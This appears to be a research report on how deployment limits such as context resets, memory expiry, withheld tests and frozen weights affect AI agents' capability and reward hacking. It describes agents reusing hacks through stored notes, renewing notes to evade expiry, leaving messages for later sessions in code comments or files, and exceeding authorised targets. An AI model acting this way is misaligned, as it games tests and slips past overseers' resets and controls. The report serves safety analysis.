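GPT-5.6 scored 8.2 points lower on Verified and 11.8 points lower on Pro when the reference tests were withheld. Part of the gain from having the tests came from extra attempts, which an agent without a supplied test didn't get. The official grader also uses these tests, so some of the gain may reflect a better fit to the grader rather than a better repair. Deployers worried about reward hacking have the most reason to hide these tests.

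Bad feedback can be worse than none. When Qwen also wrote the tests, its success rate fell from 61.2% to 57.3%. Only 22% of its tests failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference repair, compared with 88% of GPT-5.6's tests.

Tao and colleagues' design also suggests an alternative to hiding tests, which is to let the agent see the results but not edit the tests. The agent then gets feedback without being able to weaken the tests, though it could still write code that passes one test without solving the problem.

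The largest measured loss comes from engineering. *SimuVerity* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 build models in Simulink, a program for simulating systems such as controllers and circuits. Removing simulation feedback lowered its overall score from 78.46 to 7.88, and the share of its models that ran fell from all to a third.

The researchers picked ten tasks on which the agent had done well with full access, which probably exaggerates the drop, but selection alone is unlikely to explain a loss this large. The contrast with bug repair fits the earlier explanation that feedback matters most when a model can't judge its work by reading it. A model has seen a great deal of Python code, while a block diagram may look plausible and still fail to run.

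Other results suggest the same but are harder to interpret. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) reports its largest loss when a single unconstrained model replaced a system that repeatedly proposed and tested medical scoring rules. That change removed both the feedback and the rules' constraints, so the loss can't be attributed to the missing feedback alone.

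Anthropic's engineer also compared an agent working alone with a larger system that included a planner and a separate agent that tested the program and reported faults. Working alone, Opus 4.5 produced a game-making program whose games didn't respond to the player. The larger system produced a playable game but cost more than 20 times as much. With Opus 4.6, the tester was worth its cost only on work the model couldn't do reliably alone.

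Feedback can also be hard to withhold. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes agents that run machine-learning experiments and share a record of earlier trials. In one run, 57.9% of the shell commands that the researchers could analyse read files in that record. To test agents without the record, the researchers had to both remove its information from the prompts and block access to the files.

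### Frozen weights

The closest measurement of the capability lost to frozen weights comes from training done before deployment. Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B for 100 steps on bugs from a separate collection, which raised its success rate without a supplied test from 61.2% to 68.3%. With tests from GPT-5.6, the original model reached 65.3% and the trained model 73.5%. The gains from training and test feedback largely added together, so feedback in the context didn't fully replace a change to the weights.

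This doesn't measure the cost of keeping weights fixed after release, because the developers chose the training problems and knew the correct results, while a working agent would have to learn from less reliable experience. Learning in context can sometimes compete with training. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier results in which GEPA, a method that rewrites prompts after examining failures, was up to 10–20% more accurate than reinforcement learning and other prompt-writing methods, and needed far fewer attempts.

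The evidence is strongest for memory and feedback, where researchers changed one thing and kept the model the same.

| Limit | Measured cost | Where the cost is high | Where the cost is low | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context reset | Extra tokens, time and complexity; no success rates against compaction | Long projects that depend on many earlier details | Work that divides into separate parts; models that rush near their context limit | Weak: engineering reports from one company |
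| Memory limits and audits | 7 points in web research and 17 in application tasks without memory; no figure for audits | Repeated work with reliable feedback | Simple or one-off tasks; tasks where the agent can't tell which lessons are right | Fairly strong for removing memory, mostly with 2025 models |
| Restricted feedback | 1–4 points when agents couldn't run code; 8–12 without reference tests; 71 without simulation | Work that a model can't check by reading | Bugs in familiar kinds of code | Strong that the cost varies; weaker for the largest figure |
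| Cap on context length | From a loss of two runs in 75 to a 29% gain when software removed or condensed old text | Tasks that need a lot of evidence at once, or evidence the agent can't retrieve again | Searches that fill the context with stale results | Moderate: few tests set a strict cap |
| Frozen weights | No measurement after deployment; earlier training added 7 points in bug repair | Not measured | Not measured | Very weak |

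## Whether the limits can last as agents run longer

A limit that matters little in an hour of work may matter much more in a job that takes days, and developers now sell models for such jobs. According to Anthropic's June 2026 product page, *Claude Fable*, Claude Fable 5 can work for days at a time in suitable agent software, where it plans in stages, delegates to other agents and checks its own work. A deployer can't simply clear the context every hour during such a job. Weights may not always stay fixed either, since Google researchers have published a method for updating a model as people use it.

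### Windows of a million tokens and runs of several days

The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can each process about a million tokens at once, according to listings by Artificial Analysis (*Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*), TrustList (*GPT-6.2 Astra*) and AI Toolbox.

| Model | Release | Context window in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 1,000,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 1,050,000, of which up to 922,000 can be input |
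| Gemini 4 Neon | 18 November 2026 | 1,048,576, shared by input and output |

GPT-4.1-nano already had a context window of this size in 2025, and Grok 4 Fast was advertised with one twice as large. Agents probably run longer now mainly because their software summarises old text, keeps notes and divides work among several agents.

A product's context window can be much smaller than the model's maximum. AI Toolbox lists 32,000 tokens for Gemini app users without a paid plan, 128,000 on the cheapest paid plan and a million on the more expensive ones. Android Authority has criticised Google for not explaining clearly how a chat's window differs from the model's.

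Price also discourages long contexts. If a request to GPT-6.2 Astra contains more than 272,000 input tokens, OpenAI doubles the input price for the whole request. Going from 272,000 to 273,000 uncached tokens raises the input cost from $2.18 to $4.37. Many deployers will cap context length for this reason alone. But a cap this high would do little against reward hacking, because it leaves room for so many past attempts.

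Run lengths are harder to compare than context windows because developers mostly report their most impressive cases. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the new models put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours. The 30 hours covers the whole project, which several agents could have shared. On Artificial Analysis's benchmark tasks, Fable 5.2 averaged 44 minutes per task at its highest effort setting.

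A run of several days needs more text than any of these windows can hold. Artificial Analysis measured Fable 5.2's output at 103 tokens per second. At that speed, an agent that writes for 24 hours during a two-day run produces

$$103 \times 3{,}600 \times 24 \approx 8.9 \text{ million tokens},$$

or about nine full windows. The real number could be lower if the software discards old reasoning, or higher because tool results also take up space. Either way, the software would have to compact or clear the context several times before the job ended.

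Compaction doesn't necessarily make an agent forget. Anthropic summarises earlier messages for paying users who have code execution switched on, so a conversation can "continue indefinitely in most cases". It also keeps the full history, so Claude can refer to messages it has already summarised. If a deployer's software does the same, an agent could look up a hack that the summary left out.

Developers also advertise memory as a strength. In its launch post for Fable 5, Anthropic told customers that the model stays focused across millions of tokens and improves its work by using its own notes.

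### How Google's sleep framework updates a model

*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) compares today's language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep old memories but can't form new ones. A model keeps what it learned in training and can read its current context, but nothing moves from the context into the weights. The paper's remedy is for the model to alternate between a wake phase, in which it takes in new information, and a sleep phase, in which it stores that information more permanently.

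The method starts from a model whose feedforward layers (the parts of a transformer that hold much of what it learned in training) form a chain of blocks. Each block updates at its own rate. Let $\theta^{(\ell)}$ be the weights of block $\ell$, $C^{(\ell)}$ the number of steps between its updates, $\eta_t$ the learning rate and $\mathcal{L}$ the error on input $x_t$. Whenever the step number $i$ is a multiple of $C^{(\ell)}$, the block changes by

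$$\theta^{(\ell)}_{i+1} = \theta^{(\ell)}_{i} - \sum_{t=i-C^{(\ell)}}^{i} \eta_t \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta^{(\ell)}_t; x_t),$$

and at all other steps it stays the same. A block that updates every 1,000 steps changes ten times before one that updates every 10,000 steps changes once. Each change can overwrite something the fast block had learned earlier, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The model therefore sleeps just before a fast block is due to change:

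1. The software calculates the fast block's new weights but doesn't apply them yet.
2. It adds a small set of new parameters, called a low-rank expert, to the next slower block.
3. It sets up a teacher and a student. The teacher is the model as it stands. The student has the fast block's new weights and the new expert.
4. It trains only the new expert, until the student behaves like the teacher despite the change to the fast block.
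5. It applies the new weights, activates the expert, and clears any experts that earlier sleeps had added to the fast block, which frees space for new learning.
6. The model then "dreams", which means that it writes its own practice material and learns which material improves it.

The new expert can be very small. It consists of two matrices, of sizes $d \times d_{\text{low}}$ and $d_{\text{low}} \times d$. If $d$ is 4,096 and $d_{\text{low}}$ is 16, they contain about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in a full $4{,}096 \times 4{,}096$ matrix.

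For step 4, the model has little or no outside data, so it practises on text that the teacher and student generate. Training raises the objective

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{y}[r(y)] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[D(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\theta_{\text{exp}}})(y \mid x)\big]\Big],$$

where the student writes $y$ in response to $x$. The term $D$ measures how far the student's probabilities differ from the teacher's, and $\alpha$ sets how much that counts. The reward $r$ is higher when the student continues a passage as the teacher did. Part of it depends on whether the two continuations mean the same thing and part on how many tokens differ. Suppose two 100-token continuations have the same meaning but it takes 20 edits to turn one into the other. The scores are 1 for meaning and 0.8 for wording, so with equal weights the reward is 0.9. Behrouz and colleagues added this reward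 because a student trained only to match probabilities had the teacher's knowledge but used it poorly.

In the dreaming stage, the model writes several practice texts about a task, with some of its internal experts chosen at random so that the texts combine ideas it wouldn't normally connect. The software keeps the texts likely to change the model most, plus a few random ones, and trains a separate copy of the model on each. The reward for a text is 1 if its copy then does better on the task and 0 otherwise. Over time, the model learns to write more useful practice texts.

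Behrouz and colleagues tested the storage stage without dreaming on versions of Llama with 3 and 8 billion parameters. In one set of tests, the model had to sort text into categories that arrived in batches, without forgetting the earlier ones. With the storage stage, it was more accurate on all three datasets than with in-context learning alone, a method that protects important weights from change, or a method that relies on an external learner. It also did better than in-context learning at answering questions about patient records and scientific papers, and at finding several facts hidden in a long text. Adding more storage stages improved these results.

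These models are tiny compared with Fable or Astra. The experiments cover new facts, learning from a few examples, long texts and continual learning, but not reward hacking, so they provide no evidence about whether a model would store a hack as readily as a fact.

### What deployers would lose with the weights unfrozen

With fixed weights, clearing the context and the stored notes returns a model to behaviour the deployer has already tested. Suppose the model instead sleeps after each day's work, and $\theta_s$ denotes its weights after $s$ nights. A full reset then gives

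$$\pi_{\theta_s}(\cdot \mid q, \varnothing),$$

which can differ from the policy the deployer tested at $\theta_0$. If the model found a hack during the day, the overnight training could preserve it, because the student learns to imitate whatever the teacher does. McKee-Reid and colleagues saw a small version of this when they fine-tuned a model on its own high-scoring transcripts.

Dreaming could add to the problem because it rewards practice texts that raise the score on a task. If the model can raise that score by cheating, a text that teaches it to cheat earns the full reward.

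To undo a sleep that made the model worse, a deployer would need to restore a complete copy saved before that sleep. Switching off the new expert wouldn't be enough, because the software would also have changed the fast block's weights and cleared its old experts.

A company would also have to decide which customers share the updates. If all customers shared one set of weights, a hack the model learned from one customer could affect all the others. Separate weights for each customer would prevent this spread, but the company would have to store and test many models.

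The method is still at the research stage. In *The sleep framework*, an October 2026 Google Research post about it, Behrouz and Mirrokni describe models as "largely static" once deployed. The details of GPT-6.2 Astra fit that description. Its knowledge stops at 18 May 2026, six months before its release, and TrustList reports that customers can't fine-tune it.

Even so, fixed weights don't stay in service for long. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, Fable 5.1 on 1 September (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.1*), and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. A customer who adopted each version got new weights after 12 weeks and again after about 10. Stored notes can outlast all three versions, so a new model may inherit notes from a model that behaved quite differently. In the July incident at OpenAI, agents running on a different model used material that earlier agents had left behind.

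### The case that strict limits won't last

Behrouz and colleagues make the most direct argument against fixed weights. They argue that a model that can't learn after release becomes steadily more out of date, so they want to abandon the division between training and use. According to the survey *Always-On Agents*, an agent with stored memory can avoid repeating work, adapt to one person or codebase, and improve without retraining. The survey covers the risks equally, and neither work argues that deployers should drop safeguards. But if these benefits are real, a deployer who forbids memory will be at a disadvantage.

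There is some evidence of this pressure. Microsoft began relaxing Bing Chat's five-turn limit after four days because users wanted longer conversations. Memory raised scores by 7 points in one test of web research and by 17 in a test with simulated applications. A company that gives up gains of that size may lose customers to one that doesn't, although nobody has measured how many users would leave over more limited memory.

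Long jobs also make it unclear when a reset should happen. An agent that answers one question and stops has an obvious end point, but a conversation that continues through repeated summaries does not. *Always-On Agents* explains that a clear end point has been convenient for safety because, if the agent forgets everything between tasks, a designer has to check only the current prompt and tool calls. The safety argument for BoMAI, the hypothetical agent in the sealed room, also depended on an episode that ends.

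Withholding feedback also becomes harder as agents run longer, because an agent that works alone for days needs some way to notice its mistakes. Anthropic advertises that Fable 5 writes its own tests, for example. A deployer can still hide a separate grader's scores from the agent.

The most serious difficulty is that an agent can keep notes anywhere it can write. OpenAI's agents used a service for installing software for this. A deployer can close a channel like that with better isolation, but a coding agent has to write to the codebase, where it can leave a message for the next session in a comment or an extra file.

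These arguments are strongest against a single strict rule for every agent. They don't show that all limits must weaken together. For example, a deployer can clear the context and still keep a long job going if a handover note records the state of the work.

### Keeping a run long and its memory narrow

Many one-off jobs need little or no history, and better models can finish some of them sooner. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model took about 40 minutes per simulated computer task and scored 72.6%, compared with 75 minutes and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A deployer could clear everything after tasks like these and allow memory only for jobs that depend on it.

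Where memory is necessary, *Always-On Agents* focuses on what each stored item may do rather than how much an agent remembers. A larger context window lets a model read an old permission and a newer prohibition together, but it doesn't settle which one applies, who may change the permission, or how to reverse what the agent did because of it. The survey gives examples in which better recall makes things worse, such as a months-old summary that overrides fresh evidence because the software retrieves it more strongly.

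The survey describes each stored item by six properties. The right-hand column applies them to a note like those in the memory trap experiments, where an agent had learned to update outdated tests.

| Property | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | What allows the item to influence an action | A maintainer asked for these repairs |
| Scope | Which users, tasks, tools and times it covers | One program, until the current update is finished |
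| Mutability | Whether anyone can revise, replace or lock it | The agent can suggest changes, and the maintainer approves them |
| Provenance | Where it came from and how it has changed | Ten sessions in which somebody had changed the program on purpose |
| Recoverability | Whether its effects can be reversed | A list of every test the agent edited because of it |
| Actionability | Whether it is evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment | Evidence about past repairs, with no standing permission |

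An agent that forgets everything can't break rules about these properties, because it has no old permission that it could apply too broadly and no note that it could fail to delete. An agent with memory needs software to enforce the rules. The software should also fill in as many of the entries as possible. It can reliably record the session, date and user, whereas the Claude models often turned a permission for one chore into a general rule when they wrote the note themselves.

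Limiting an agent's memory to one project can sacrifice less useful learning than resetting it often. Much of what an agent learns on a project, such as where the files are or how to start the program, has no use elsewhere. If the agent in the earlier example divides its 100 attempts among five projects and carries nothing between them, its expected uses of a hack fall from 57 to 17, and it still keeps what it learns within each project. It loses more when lessons apply everywhere, like those in the playbook that helped an agent use simulated applications.

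Expiry dates matter more the longer an agent runs. Suppose an agent has a chance $p$ of finding a hack on each attempt and records it in a note that expires after $L$ further attempts. Suppose also that the software clears the context often enough for the note to be the only way to carry the hack forward. It takes $1/p$ attempts on average to find the hack, followed by $L$ attempts that use it, and then the search starts again. Over a long period, the share of attempts that use the hack is

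$$\frac{L}{L + 1/p}.$$

With $p = 2\%$, the share is $10/60$, or 17%, if a note lasts ten attempts, and 50% if it lasts 50. Without an expiry date, the share approaches 100% as the run gets longer. Expiry helps much less if the agent finds hacks easily. At $p = 30\%$, a limit of ten attempts still leaves a share of 75%.

The formula also holds only if the agent can't renew the note. An agent that copies its old notes into a new file before they expire would keep the hack indefinitely, and rewording makes the copies hard to detect. To prevent this, the software would have to apply the note's original date to anything the agent writes while using it, which would also make useful knowledge expire.

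So the reply to the case against limits is sound in principle, but it depends on tools that are still uncommon. *Always-On Agents*, a survey that classified 435 works but doesn't claim to cover the whole field, found that researchers had concentrated more on storing and retrieving memories than on controlling, correcting or removing them. The survey also included a small pilot, which illustrated that current memory software doesn't expose some of the information needed to enforce such rules.

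### Training models to respect the scope of a note

If the training that Liang and colleagues suggest stopped models from applying old permissions too broadly, a deployer could allow a larger memory without having to catch every badly worded note. Nobody has tested this directly.

After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI built an evaluation that tests whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what it has permission to do. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded the authorised target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none. This large improvement within a few months suggests that developers can change how closely a model keeps to the limits of its task.

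Sol and Astra may have been tested under different conditions, because OpenAI specifies that Sol ran without production safeguards but doesn't say whether Astra did. Zero failures is also weaker evidence in a small test than in a large one. After 100 cases without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence.

Current instructions usually state a task's limits, but a note may not record the limits that apply to it. A model can't respect a condition it has no record of, though it can learn to check before acting on an old permission. In the memory trap experiments, Fable 5 acted unsafely because of notes far less often than older Claude models did, but the results can't show which change in training was responsible.

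### Undoing what a memory has done

Rollback, which returns an agent's memory to an earlier state, would let a deployer allow broad memory at first and remove the harmful parts after discovering them. The speed of discovery and removal matters as much as an expiry date. If reviewers find and remove a hack after an average of $L$ further attempts, the formula above gives the same share of attempts that use it.

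Deleting one note is easy, but its contents may have spread to a summary, another agent's notes and a file in the workspace. Suppose a hack exists in four such places and the software has a 90% chance of removing each copy. The chance that it removes all four is

$$0.9^4 \approx 0.66,$$

so about a third of the time the agent can still find it. Something similar happened at OpenAI, where messages on the shared board outlasted resets of the agents' own memories.

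A rollback also can't undo a sent email or a payment. *Always-On Agents* therefore calls for a record that links each outside action to the memory that authorised it, so that someone can find and repair the consequences. The survey describes rollback as the rarest capability in the memory lifecycle. It also treats rollback as a possible target for attackers, since anyone who can restore an old state might bring back a permission the user has withdrawn.

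Rollback is the defence against reward hacking with the least evidence. Versioned files and backups are ordinary software, so restoring a single store should be reliable, but no experiment has measured how often an agent repeats a hack after a deployer has tried to remove it from everywhere the agent can read.

### Testing the model and its memory together

The best-supported substitute is to test an agent repeatedly with the memory it has built up. Al-Tawaha and colleagues did this and found increases in unsafe behaviour that a test with an empty memory would have missed. *Always-On Agents* proposes a broader protocol, AOEP-v0, which replays a series of events and scores both the quality of the agent's answers and how it changes and repairs its stored information. The protocol has only been piloted so far.

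Cost limits how often a deployer can run such tests. By the earlier calculation, a deployer needs 59 tasks to be reasonably sure of catching a memory that causes unsafe behaviour 5% of the time. Artificial Analysis puts the average cost of one of its benchmark tasks at $26.54 for Fable 5.2 at its highest setting. With tasks of that size, checking one memory once would cost

$$59 \times \$26.54 \approx \$1{,}570.$$

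That is affordable for an agent that handles payments for a large company, but not for a million personal assistants that each have a different memory. Shorter tasks and cheaper settings would reduce the cost. A deployer could also, with users' consent, test a random sample of their memories, which would reveal common problems but probably miss a hack that only one agent had found.

Repeated testing also works best when little else changes between rounds. A deployer needs a new round when the memory has grown substantially, when the agent gains a new tool, and when the developer replaces the model, which happened twice in five months for Fable. If models start to sleep, deployers would also need a new round after every update to the weights. Each of those rounds would have to include the tests with an empty memory, which a deployer can currently run just once for each version of a model.
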